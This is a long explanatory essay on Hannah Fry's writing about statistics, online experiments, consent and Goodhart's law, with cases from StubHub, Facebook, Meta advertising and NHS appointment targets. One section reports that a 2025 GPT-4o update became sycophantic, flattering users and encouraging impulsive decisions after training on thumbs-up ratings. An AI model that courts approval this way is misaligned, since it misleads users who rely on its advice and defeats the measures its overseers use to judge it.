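# Hannah Fry's New Yorker essays on data, online experiments and the limits of numbers

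## The essays and the ideas they rely on

Hannah Fry is a British mathematician, author and broadcaster. She moved to her chair at Cambridge in January 2025 from University College London, where she was Professor in the Mathematics of Cities, according to the University of Cambridge's *Hannah Fry appointed as Cambridge's first Professor of Public Understanding of Mathematics* (2024). Her 2018 book *Hello World* is about the algorithms that affect daily life.

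Four of Fry's essays for The New Yorker deal with what numbers can and cannot show. "What Statistics Can and Can't Tell Us About Ourselves" (September 2019) is about the gap between patterns in a population and what happens to one person. "Big Tech Is Testing You" (24 February 2020) covers the experiments that technology companies run on their users. "What Data Can't Do" (issue of 29 March 2021) is about measurement and how it goes wrong. "When Graphs Are a Matter of Life and Death" (2021) is a short history of drawing data. This account of the essays is based on published commentary and short quotations.

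The 2019 essay discusses Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer and mathematician who in the 1830s began to wonder whether human lives might follow regular paths, as planets do. He called the idea "social physics". JD Supra's *Go figure* quotes a passage in which Fry finds the idea unsettling but thinks his main findings still stand. Those findings apply to crowds, however, and FlowingData's *Useful and not so useful statistics* (2019) quotes Fry at greater length on things nobody can explain about individuals, such as why some smokers never get lung cancer and why one identical twin falls ill while the other stays well. Her example of a successful prediction engine is Amazon's recommendation algorithm, which is worth a huge sum to the company even though it is wrong most of the time. If, for example, shoppers buy 1% of the products shown to them at random and 3% of those the algorithm picks,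 the algorithm triples sales while failing 97% of the time.

Doctors may want evidence from patients just like the one they are treating, but the closer the match, the smaller the group and the less reliable the result. Fry retells a story about this from the epidemiologist Richard Peto, which Bellwether's *A Fun Read on Statistics and Probability* (2019) singles out. Peto's team had studied the effects of aspirin, and a journal wanted the results broken down by type of patient. Peto thought it "scientifically stupid" to draw conclusions from anything but the whole, because smaller groups are more likely to produce flukes, but the journal insisted and he gave in. If a drug does nothing and its patients are divided into twenty separate groups, each tested by the usual standard, which gives a false positive one time in twenty, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about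 64 percent.

Graphs help with a different problem, which is noticing how uncertain a number is. *The Information Visualization Revolution* quotes Fry's example of Michael van Langren, a seventeenth-century astronomer who had conflicting estimates of the distance in longitude between Toledo and Rome. He drew the estimates as a graph instead of listing them in a table, as was normal, and this made the disagreement obvious. He warned his royal reader that if Europe's astronomers could not place Rome, their figures for the Indies must be far worse.

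"Big Tech Is Testing You" (2020) and "What Data Can't Do" are review essays, in which a critic discusses new books while making a case of her own. Some of their claims are therefore Fry's and others come from the books under review, and the two are easy to confuse. In "Big Tech Is Testing You", Fry writes that a further transformation, driven by experimentation, "is in the air", and in the next sentence she attributes that argument to the book she is reviewing, *The Power of Experiments*. The bookseller Abbey's quotes only the first sentence on its page for the book, as praise from The New Yorker.

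### Experiments and what they can settle

A randomised experiment assigns people to groups by chance, so that a difference in results can be put down to the treatment. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Power of Experiments* describes one that British tax collectors ran with the Behavioural Insights Team, a unit that social scientists and civil servants set up in 2010. They sent different versions of a reminder letter to people who had not paid. One version had two extra sentences, saying that nine out of ten people in the country pay on time and that the reader was in the small minority who had not. It brought in millions of pounds more than the original.

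Random assignment matters here because late payers differ in many ways. Some are broke and some are forgetful. If officials had chosen who got the new letter, they might have unintentionally picked the people most likely to pay anyway. A random draw spreads the broke and the forgetful across both groups, and does the same for differences nobody thought to record. The groups will still differ a little by luck, but statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce. That difference shrinks as the groups grow, and quadrupling the number of people halves the typical error.

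Michael Luca and Max Bazerman, both professors at Harvard Business School, wrote *The Power of Experiments*, which Fry reviewed in 2020. They argue that experiments have permanently moved beyond the laboratory and that organisations should use them for far more of their decisions. Anyone who has used Facebook, Google or Netflix, they write, has probably taken part in one without knowing it. A favourite example comes from Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, who saw no reason for senior executives to debate whether a blue or a yellow background would draw more clicks on an advertisement when the company could find out. In *Want to Make Better Decisions?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Luca and Bazerman wrote that Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year.

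The economist David McKenzie reviewed the book's cases in the World Bank's *Learning from how Tech Companies do Experiments*, and the eBay case is the best argument for the method. The company was spending about $50 million a year on Google advertisements, and plenty of people clicked on them and then bought something. But someone who types "eBay" into a search engine is already going to eBay, and would probably have clicked the free link underneath. So eBay turned the advertisements off in some markets but not others, and did the same for different search terms. Much of the money turned out to be wasted, though the advertisements were worth buying for products that people do not readily associate with eBay. A simple count of clicks would not have shown this difference.

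The reviewer in the Stanford Social Innovation Review found Luca and Bazerman's book unsettling because nearly all the problems in it are small. The book's own material gives this view some support. One of its larger successes is automatic enrolment in retirement savings plans, which by some estimates has led millions of people to save nearly $30 billion. Richard Thaler, the economist behind it, called that an easy problem, since people only had to do nothing. Results were poor when people had to act. A team of 27 scientists tested 53 programmes to make 63,000 members of an American gym chain exercise more, and by the reviewer's account no improvement outlasted the 28 days of the programme.

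The complaint is partly fair, but the experiment was useful even though the programme failed. Without it, the scientists might still believe in their reminders and motivational texts. And one of the book's cases does concern a large social problem. Luca and a co-author sent Airbnb hosts rental requests that were identical except for the guest's name, and requests from guests with distinctively African American names were 16 percent less likely to be accepted. Earlier evidence of discrimination had worried people but was weak enough for the company to deny. The experiment helped force changes to the site's design, though it measured the discrimination without showing how to end it. Airbnb set up its own team to test remedies and had not published the findings when McKenzie wrote.

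The line beneath the headline of Fry's *Big Tech Is Testing You* (2020) raises the question of whether companies, which now test people on a vast scale without public scrutiny, have remembered the lessons of earlier experiments. Her concern is consent, which even a well-designed trial can fail to obtain.

People who run a trial that nobody objects to can still be misled if they measure the wrong thing. StubHub, a ticket resale site, tested whether to show its fees at the start or only at checkout. Customers bought more often and chose more expensive tickets when the fees were hidden. StubHub followed them for a year and found that those who had seen the fees late were somewhat less likely to return in the next few months, though not by enough to cancel the extra revenue. A one-year test could not show how much the site's reputation would suffer over five or ten years.

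### Proxies, categories and the judgement in a count

StubHub's revenue was a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what one cares about. Exam marks are a common example. Parents and governments care about education but can't measure it directly, so they look at marks, which leave out much of it. The 2021 data essay is mainly about proxies and the trouble that starts when people are rewarded for the proxy itself (Goodhart's law).

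Fry was reviewing two books whose authors disagree about numbers. In *Counting*, the American political scientist Deborah Stone (2020) argues that every number, even the simplest tally, starts with somebody's decision about what counts; her first chapter is titled "There's No Such Thing as a Raw Number". She had worked out the argument earlier, while writing the book. In *The 2017 James Madison Award Lecture*, Stone (2018) illustrated it with a Dr. Seuss children's book about a parade of fish, no two of them alike. To count the fish, somebody first has to decide what makes them all fish, and then ignore their colours, their speeds and the fact that one has a little car. Adults forget this step, which Stone calls "intellectual coercion", because they learned it before they went to school.

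In Stone's next case, unlike the fish example, the choice of what to count has real consequences. The case is the United Nations indicator of violence against women. An expert committee listed acts that would count as violence, surveyors were to ask women in each country which of these they had experienced, and the number who said yes would give the country's figure. At a meeting in 2009, some Bangladeshi members proposed adding acts of psychological violence, including throwing a wife out of the house, rebuking her for giving birth to a girl, and marrying another woman as well. Most of their suggestions did not make the final list. Stone grants that much of what is on the list happens in Bangladesh too. But the survey cannot measure acts left off the list, and a reader who sees only the final number cannot tell what the committee left out.

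She is even more critical of the "value of a statistical life", the dollar figure that American agencies use to judge safety rules. Officials estimate how many deaths a rule would prevent, multiply by the value of one life, and compare the result with the rule's cost. For example, if a life is valued at $8 million, a rule that would prevent 100 deaths has a benefit of $800 million and passes if it costs $750 million. At $7 million per life the same rule fails, though the pollution and the people at risk are the same. The Environmental Protection Agency cut its figure by just under $1 million in 2008, and some proposed pollution rules were then no longer worth their projected cost. Stone thinks the arithmetic hides a disagreement about values without resolving it.

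Tim Harford, the British economist and author of *The Data Detective* (2021), and Stone disagree with Darrell Huff for opposite reasons. Huff's *How to Lie with Statistics* (1954) became the most successful book on the subject. Stone thinks he was too trusting because he supposed that numbers are sound until crooks corrupt them, whereas she finds human choices in them from the start. She even calls all statistics lies, in the sense that they are made up, like poems. Harford (2022), in *How to Truth with Statistics*, thinks Huff taught people to trust statistics too little. Scepticism is healthy, he writes, but not if it "curdles into cynicism".

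Harford's best evidence comes from 1954, the year Huff's book appeared, when Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published one of the first convincing studies to show that smoking causes lung cancer. In Literary Hub's *How Statistics Can Validate Our Beliefs... or Trick Us*, Harford points out that British rates of the disease had risen sixfold in fifteen years, and that people could notice the rise only by looking at statistics for the whole country. He therefore compares statistics to an astronomer's telescope. His practical advice is modest. Louis Marc Ducharme, who was the chief statistician of the International Monetary Fund, reviewed the book in Finance & Development's *Adding It All Up* (2021) and wrote that Harford wants readers to do things like pause, notice their own biases, and ask what exactly was measured and in whom.

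### Fry's position

Fry takes Stone's complaints seriously but ends up closer to Harford's view. Commentators on "What Data Can't Do" tend to quote the same passage, in which she calls numbers "a poor substitute for the richness and color of the real world" and, three sentences later, "the most powerful instrument we have" for understanding it. She says both can be true. FlowingData also quotes the passage and connects it with her 2019 essay and *Hello World*.

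Fry takes her example from the pandemic. Goforth's *The uses and limits of numbers* reproduces a passage in which she lists what the Covid statistics miss, starting with what it is like to work in intensive care or to lose someone. Even the death counts cover a tidy category, such as deaths within 28 days of a positive test, rather than all the people the virus killed. That category leaves out a patient who died on the thirtieth day and can include one who died of something else. Fry still thinks there is no way except through numbers to learn how deadly the virus is or which measures work against it.

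Stone disagrees with the second half of this. In an interview with DataJournalism.com, *Tackling quantitative imperialism*, she said that many mathematicians and economists, including some who criticise the use of numbers well, still call them the most powerful tool for understanding reality. She thinks categorising is the most powerful, because people have to decide what belongs together before they can count it. She also mentioned Fry's statement that numbers are a source of comfort. Stone agreed that they had been comforting during the pandemic, but thought the certainty they offered was an illusion.

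The abstract of Stone's talk in the University of Miami's *Data Citizens* (2020) series calls counting and measurement "tremendously useful tools" but warns against relying on them to settle moral and political conflicts. She is also right that categories come before counting. But doctors had the categories "smoker" and "lung cancer" well before 1954, and Doll and Hill still had to count to show that smoking led to lung cancer. Stone is more convincing when she says that counting reveals little about a person's character or a marriage. Fry has less to say against her here, having written in 2019 that individual lives remain "boundlessly unpredictable" despite the promises of big data. Fry's claim is strongest for questions about millions of people at once, such as those about the virus and cigarettes.

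## Online experiments and the question of consent

Technology companies usually answer questions about millions of people with an A/B test, a randomised experiment that shows different versions of a product to different users and compares what they do. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022) lists Airbnb, Netflix and Uber among the companies that invest heavily in the method. Two visitors to the same website now rarely see exactly the same version of it, according to *Cultures of Experimentation* (Kaerlein, 2022), which cites a report from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, of 30 billion possible variants in a two-week period. A site needs only 35 simultaneous tests, each with two versions, to exceed that number, since 2³⁵ is about 34 billion.

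### How an A/B test works

The company first picks a metric, the number it will use to compare the versions, such as the share of visitors who buy something. Software then assigns each visitor to a version at random and records the assignment, so that the same person keeps seeing the same page. After a set period, analysts compare the metric in the two groups and work out how big a difference chance could have produced. Somebody then decides whether to adopt the change.

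Suppose a shop shows its old checkout page to 10,000 people and a new one to another 10,000. On the old page 500 people buy something (5.0 percent), and on the new page 560 do (5.6 percent), a difference of 0.6 percentage points. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that difference, is √(0.050 × 0.950/10,000 + 0.056 × 0.944/10,000), or about 0.32 points. Such estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95 percent of the time, so the 95 percent interval is 0.6 plus or minus 0.62, or −0.02 to 1.22 points. The interval just includes zero, so the 60 extra sales could be due to chance.

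If 40,000 people see each page and the rates stay the same, the standard error halves and the interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9 points. The new page then almost certainly sells more. A large site can gather that many visitors quickly, so it can test changes too small for most customers to notice. But a team that checks the result every hour and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero will often mistake a fluke for a real difference, because each check adds another chance of a fluke, as each extra subgroup did in Peto's aspirin trial. Companies that sell testing software have developed statistical methods for monitoring a test while it runs.

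### StubHub's late fees

*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) describes the StubHub test, which followed these steps closely. Between 19 and 31 August 2015, the company showed half of its American visitors full prices from the start, as it had since January 2014. The other half saw the fee, about 15 percent of the ticket price, only at checkout. The test included several million people. The software assigned them to a group when they first opened a page for an event, so they had no chance to agree to it.

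Visitors who saw the fee late spent almost 21 percent more over the ten days the researchers tracked. They were 14 percent more likely to buy at least once, and those who bought chose seats that cost nearly 6 percent more. Many gave up when the fee appeared at checkout, but enough carried on to more than make up for the lost sales. Experience helped only a little, as even people who had visited the site ten or more times spent 15 percent more when the fee came late.

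With millions of users, the researchers could also detect faults in the test itself. The software had put 50.11 percent of visitors in the late-fee group, which was too far from half to be chance. They found that everyone who logged in during the first half hour had been put in that group, and that users of one combination of browser and operating system were more likely to be put there. They excluded both sets of people, about a third of the site's traffic, from the main analysis, but including them made little difference to the main results.

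A person who looks at tickets on a phone and buys on a laptop may land in both groups. An earlier StubHub test, in 2012, avoided this by assigning matches rather than people to the groups. StubHub normally showed fees late at that time, but it showed them early for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches, and customers were about 12 percent less likely to buy tickets to those. The evidence is weaker because with so few matches, luck alone would produce a gap that large about 8 percent of the time, but the effect was in the same direction as in the later test.

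The long-run evidence is less clear. Blake and colleagues found that, among people who bought during the 2015 test, those who saw the fee late were 3.3 percent less likely to abandon the site over the next twelve months. That conflicts with the account in which such customers came back somewhat less often. The comparison covers only buyers, and the late fee changed who bought, so the two groups were no longer alike. Nobody could track the people who saw the fee, left and never logged in.

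StubHub's 2015 test reliably showed that the company could make more money by hiding fees from customers for longer. After the test, StubHub went back to showing fees late in the purchase across the whole site. In August 2024 the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued the company over hidden fees and other design tactics, according to Deceptive Design, a website about manipulative design.

### Facebook and the lessons of older research

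Fry asked in The New Yorker about the lessons of earlier experiments, including some in psychology. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, volunteers who thought they were helping with a study of memory obeyed orders to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. Researchers now normally have to obtain informed consent, meaning that people agree to take part after learning what the study involves. An ethics committee also reviews the plan beforehand, because participants cannot always judge the risks and researchers have a reason to play them down.

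Kaerlein notes that scholars have placed a Facebook experiment in the same tradition as Milgram's. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock's *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) describes the experiment, which tested whether people pick up emotions from what their friends post. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, its main stream of friends' posts, for 689,003 people. Software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one such word from a standard list. It then hid between 10 and 90 percent of the positive posts from some users, depending on the person, and did the same with negative posts for others. Each group had its own control group, for which the software hid a similar number of posts at random. Users could still see the hidden posts on their friends' own pages.

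When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had similarly small effects in the opposite direction. The largest difference was 0.02 standard deviations, a fiftieth of the usual spread between people. Kramer and his co-authors argued that even the smallest effect would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook.

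Counting words is a rough way to measure feelings, since people may match the tone of a conversation without feeling any different. The researchers replied that copying alone could not explain why people wrote more positive words when they saw fewer negative posts. The small average effect is some reassurance about harm, but it reveals little about the effect on the few users who may have been depressed that week, a risk that Kaerlein says the researchers did not consider.

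The paper stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined. This is hard to accept, because nobody told them about the experiment and, by Kaerlein's account, Facebook added research to its terms only four months after running it. The ethics review was no better. Two of the three authors had been at Cornell University and helped design the study, but Cornell's ethics board decided that it fell outside the university's rules because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote that such rules did not bind Facebook, a private company. He defended the decision to publish, but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

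### Is an experiment worse than an untested change?

Facebook's defenders can point out that its software was already hiding posts. Friends write far more than anyone can read, so an algorithm chooses what to show, and the company keeps changing that algorithm without asking users. Defenders can argue that if Facebook may give either of two versions to everyone, it shouldn't need special permission to give each version to half of its users and compare the results.

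*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument with a case from education. The publisher Pearson had teaching software that gave students no encouragement. It added encouraging messages at some schools but not others, and drew public criticism when the press found out. The students who got no messages attempted more problems. If Pearson had followed its instincts and encouraged everyone, it would probably have made the software worse and heard no complaints.

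To see how common this reaction is, Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some read that he prints it on doctors' badges, some that he hangs it on posters, and some that he assigns patients at random to one method or the other to learn which works better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5, participants rated the badge 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. Healthcare workers reacted the same way. In the four studies where the researchers coded people's comments, 18 percent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Under 1 percent said so about the badge or the poster, although nobody had asked those patients either.

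*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) suggests that much of this dislike of experiments could be a statistical illusion. Suppose 30 percent of people cannot eat a dessert with dairy and a different 30 percent cannot eat one with peanuts. Each dessert alone would draw objections from 30 percent, but an experiment that might serve either would draw objections from 60 percent, even if none of them minded experiments. The fair comparison is between the experiment and whichever option each person likes less. Meyer's participants had each rated only one thing, so the critics estimated this by pairing answers from different people. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the dislike of experiments disappeared. The critics had other objections to the remaining two, including that a director who knows of two life-saving reminders and withholds one looks callous.

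In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) had the same 1,955 participants rate both the experiments and the options being compared. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower than people's own less preferred option. About a quarter of participants objected to the experiment but to neither of the options it compared. This answers the statistical complaint, though not the one about the hospital director. However, 37 percent ranked the experiment as the best of the three choices.

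In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mažar (2023) and two co-authors repeated the original study, ran six variations on it, and concluded that the effect was not robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the exact repeat had worked perfectly, and that the variations changed so many things at once that nobody could tell which had mattered. Dur, Non and colleagues (2023) surveyed a representative sample of Dutch voters for *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?* and found strong support for experiments with public policy, especially among people without firm views on the policy in question. Some people seem to dislike experiments as such in some settings, but researchers have not worked out which settings.

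The moral argument does not depend on the survey results, but it has limits. Meyer and colleagues accept that it is often reasonable to want consent before anyone imposes an untested policy, so a person who wants to be consistent could demand consent more often instead of less. The argument also applies only when both versions are acceptable. Dietvorst and colleagues mention OkCupid, a dating site that misled customers about how well they matched a potential date. That would have been wrong with or without a control group, and much the same is true of StubHub's fees. Facebook's study is a harder case because hiding some posts was routine, but few users would have expected the company to do it to see whether their own writing became gloomier.

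Asking for consent first can spoil an experiment, because people who know what a test is about may behave differently. For sensitive subjects, *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests that researchers use a website they control, where they can ask for consent or, if that would ruin the test, explain everything to participants afterwards.

### Advertising tests that are not fully random

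Outside researchers often use the platforms' own tools instead. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* used Meta's A/B testing tool to compare advertisements for Covid vaccination in six countries by counting clicks to sign-up sites. The researchers did not seek consent, and their ethics board approved this because they would see only totals. They relied on Meta's statement that the tool shows each version to users at random.

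Meta randomly assigns users to be eligible for one of two advertisements. Whether an eligible user sees it depends on an auction, in which the company's software weighs the advertiser's bid and a prediction of how that user will respond. The software makes a separate prediction for each advertisement, so the two can reach different kinds of people. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, use the example of a landscaper who wants to know whether to advertise her gardens as beautiful or as good for the environment. Invented numbers show how the test could mislead her. Suppose nature lovers click on the beauty advertisement 10 percent of the time and on the environmental one 9 percent, while home decorators click 2 percent and 1 percent of the time. If the software shows the beauty advertisement to an audience that is 80 percent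 decorators, and the environmental one to an audience that is 80 percent nature lovers, the overall click rates are 3.6 and 7.4 percent. The environmental advertisement appears about twice as effective, although it does worse with both groups. The landscaper cannot correct for this because the platform does not tell her who belongs to which group.

*On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests* (Cornil, Boegershausen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 published studies that used these tools and found that most were wrongly presented as randomised experiments.

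The most extensive data come from *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025), by Burtch, Moakler and colleagues. Four of its five authors work for Meta, one of them part-time. They compared the people who saw each version in 181,890 A/B tests on traits such as age, location and past activity. In 22 percent of these comparisons, the audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful gap. They also examined 3,204 of what Meta calls Lift tests, in which a random group of users sees no advertisement from the campaign. In those tests, the figure was 0.16 percent. Lift tests avoid the problem because the software chooses an audience in the same way for both groups and withholds the advertisement from one of them at the last moment.

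Burtch and colleagues say that Meta's A/B tests work as intended, and this is true for many advertisers. A shop that wants to know which advertisement will bring in more customers on Facebook should want the test to include targeting, because the real campaign will too. But companies can go wrong if they draw wider conclusions from these tests. In UBC Sauder's *Facebook is constantly experimenting on consumers* (2025), David Hardisty, one of Cornil's co-authors, warns that a very successful advertisement may only have reached a small group who love it, and that a company that redesigned its products to match the advertisement could put off everybody else.

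In the vaccination study, a difference in results between two messages could therefore partly reflect who saw them. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving both versions identical settings and choosing by hand where they appear. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in tests that did this strictly, but only three of the 181,890 tests qualified, and a search through two years of records found 17 more. The StubHub and News Feed experiments do not have this flaw, because in each the company directly controlled what each user saw.

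### The GPT-4o update

A test with a sound comparison can still lead a company to the wrong decision. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. It also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

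OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main score that had kept flattery in check.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users, tracking measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The users seemed to like the model. The company's automated tests also looked good, though none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off but had no measurement to support this. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

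The thumbs-up button had a part in both the training and the test. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well on a measure of approval, whether or not its advice is good. Testing more users would not have helped, because a larger sample only measures the same thing more precisely. StubHub's test had a similar weakness, since it mostly recorded what people did before they had time to reconsider. The comparison is not Fry's, because she published her essay five years before the update, though she has since spoken about sycophancy.

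The episode gives some support to Meyer's side of the argument about consent. The release reached far more people than the small number in the test, at a time when, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over problems it cannot measure well, even when A/B tests look good. It also plans to try some updates first on volunteers, who will at least have agreed to take part. But people who sign up to try unfinished software may not be the ones who ask a chatbot for deeply personal advice, a use that OpenAI admitted it had not focused on.

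## Targets, proxies and predictions about individuals

Thumbs-up ratings became a worse guide to ChatGPT's quality once OpenAI trained the model to earn them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made the original remark in a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975.

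Governments at the time were beginning to fight inflation by limiting the amount of money in the economy, because the two had tended to rise together. Goodhart warned that a pattern in the figures is likely to break down when officials start using it "for control purposes". If officials limit one kind of bank deposit, for example, banks can offer customers another kind that the official figure leaves out, and the figure becomes a worse measure of how much people can spend. Goodhart called his warning a "throwaway remark", according to Radix's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper about the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'*.

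### The 48-hour appointment

In 2000 the British government set a target that by 2004 every National Health Service (NHS) patient in England should be able to see a general practitioner (GP), or family doctor, within 48 hours, and a nurse or other professional within 24. Patients at the time were lucky to get an appointment in two or three days. Ward (2005), in *The patient will see you now*, put the annual bonus for meeting the target at £3,875 for the average practice, due to rise to £6,200 in 2006. Triggle (2005), the BBC's health reporter, gave a higher figure of £9,000 in *Why GPs dislike the 48-hour target*.

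The official figure recorded whether a practice could offer an appointment within two working days. Suppose a practice has 100 appointments a day and 110 people want one, 70 of them soon and 40 later. If the practice lets the 40 book ahead, it has 60 appointments left for the other 70, so a queue builds up and the practice soon misses the target. If it stops taking advance bookings, everybody has to ring on the day. The first 100 callers get prompt appointments, and the other ten get an engaged tone. The practice sees no more patients than before, but it now appears to meet the target.

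Many practices stopped taking advance bookings. On 28 April 2005, a week before a general election, audience member Diana Church told Tony Blair on the BBC's *Question Time* that she could not book an appointment for the following week because her surgery only took bookings up to 48 hours ahead. "That is news to me," Blair replied, and he admitted that this way of applying the target was "absurd", according to *Blair tackled on 48 hour target*.

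His health ministers already knew about the problem. Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament, shows that the Conservative MP Chris Grayling had described it two years earlier. John Hutton, the minister, answered that the government had never told practices to refuse advance bookings. That was true, but practices had a financial reason to refuse them anyway. By the following year, Hutton was telling MPs that local health trusts had to check that patients could book ahead, as Hansard (2004) records.

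Triggle reported that doctors' leaders thought as many as one practice in five had at first stopped taking advance bookings. The official share was 12.4 percent in November 2004 and 3.6 percent the following March. But Public Finance's *Too few GPs real cause of appointment chaos* (2005) reported that 30 percent of 117,000 patients surveyed said they could not book more than two days ahead. The official figures and the survey could both be right, since a practice that released only a few appointments in advance would still count as offering them.

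The figures for the target itself were just as far apart. The Department of Health said that 99.9 percent of patients could see a GP within 48 hours. In a 2004 survey that Ward cites, only 54 percent said they had been seen within two working days. Some patients had chosen to wait. Among those who waited a day or more, 41 percent wanted a particular doctor and 11 percent found an earlier time inconvenient, but another 41 percent waited because no doctor was free sooner.

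Lord Warner, a health minister, said there was no excuse for refusing advance bookings, since about two-thirds of practices managed to offer both, according to The Independent's *Complaints over GP appointments still await a cure*. He had a point, though offering both was harder for practices with too few doctors. Researchers also disagree about whether the policy made it harder for patients to see their usual doctor. *Access or continuity*, a review of the research, describes a comparison of three practices which found that it did. In a larger study, researchers posing as patients rang 48 practices and found that those using the new booking system were no more or less likely to offer the preferred GP.

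### What the targets achieved

According to government figures, the share of patients who could get a GP appointment within two working days rose from 51 percent in 1997 to 86 percent in February 2003. Michael Dixon, a GP whose practice had dropped advance bookings and brought them back after complaints, told the BBC that long waits were "a thing of the past". The rise does not prove that the two-day target worked, however, because the NHS also gained 1,200 GPs over the same period.

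Better evidence comes from English hospitals, where the government set separate targets for waiting times and put heavy pressure on managers to meet them. Scotland did not adopt the same regime, so researchers could use it as a rough control group. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) found that the targets reduced waiting times, and did not find that hospitals had neglected less closely measured work or that patients left in worse health. England and Scotland differed in other ways, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment, but it is good evidence that people do not always respond to a target by cheating or cutting corners elsewhere.

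When a new government relaxed several of these targets in June 2010, Chris Ham, chief executive of the health think tank The King's Fund (2010), said they had been effective in reducing waits and wondered whether waits would now gradually rise again. Keith Brent of the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, agreed that the targets had improved the NHS in many respects but said they had also pressured staff to make inappropriate decisions, according to 4NI's *NHS targets abolished in bureaucracy cut*.

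One remedy for a bad target is to measure what it left out. From 2006 the government used an annual patient survey to reward practices for offering advance booking as well as quick appointments. Kontopantelis, Roland and Reeves (2010), in *Patient experience of access to primary care*, analysed almost two million replies from the 2007–08 survey. Of those who had tried, 86.2 percent could get an appointment within two working days and 76.0 percent could book further ahead. The share who could not book ahead was therefore 24 percent, compared with 30 percent in 2005, though these were different surveys and only 41 percent of people replied to the later one. Workers who could not take time off to see a doctor had more reason than most to plan, but only 60.6 percent of them managed to book ahead.

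The government could have found the problem sooner by trying the target in a few randomly chosen areas and surveying patients there and elsewhere. It did not pilot its main reward scheme for GPs either, as the National Audit Office's *NHS Pay Modernisation* (2008) points out. The scheme, which began in 2004, paid practices according to points earned for tasks such as keeping a register of patients with high blood pressure and checking them regularly. Practices earned 91 percent of the points, compared with the 75 percent officials expected, and the scheme cost £155 million more than planned in its first year. Without a pilot, officials had little information to tell whether practices had improved their care, improved only their records, or already been doing most of the work.

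The government stopped enforcing the GP target, among others, in 2010, according to Digital Health's *NHS ordered to halve management costs*. A version of it has since returned. Under the GP contract for 2026–27, practices must respond on the same day to clinically urgent requests and may not ask patients to make contact another day, according to NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts. A GP or another trained professional decides what is urgent. That judgement deals with an old complaint that doctors had to see a patient with a sore throat as quickly as anyone else. But a practice under pressure could meet the new rule by calling fewer requests urgent.

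### Deciding what to count

Even when people count honestly and nobody is rewarded for the result, someone has to decide what to include. Stone's example was the United Nations indicator of violence against women, from which the experts left out most of the acts that Bangladeshi members had proposed. The UN's Statistical Commission endorsed nine core indicators in 2013, and the *Guidelines for Producing Statistics on Violence against Women* (2014) explain how to run the surveys. The nine do include psychological violence by a partner, but it was difficult to choose which acts should represent it in every country.

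The choice of which acts to count can change which country looks more violent. Suppose researchers survey 1,000 women in each of two countries. In the first, 200 women have experienced an act on the official list, and another 100 have experienced only acts that are missing from it. In the second, the numbers are 250 and 20. The official rates are 20 and 25 percent, so the second country appears more violent. If the researchers add the missing acts, the rates become 30 and 27 percent, and the first country appears more violent.

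The experts could not have avoided this by looking up the correct definition. In a glossary for the UN's population agency, Jansen (2016) notes that the terms have no universally agreed definitions, and that usage varies between cultures and between professions such as medicine and law. Each country could write its own list, which might describe women's lives there more accurately. But comparing countries requires agreed measurements, according to a United Nations report.

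The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks all large collections of data involve this trade-off. His example in *The Limits of Data* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2024) is marking his students' essays. He writes each student several paragraphs of comments, which can reflect what they have discussed in class and whether the student wants to be a nurse or a journalist. He also gives a letter grade. A university can average thousands of grades, and an employer who has never met him can understand them, but only because grades leave out nearly everything in the comments.

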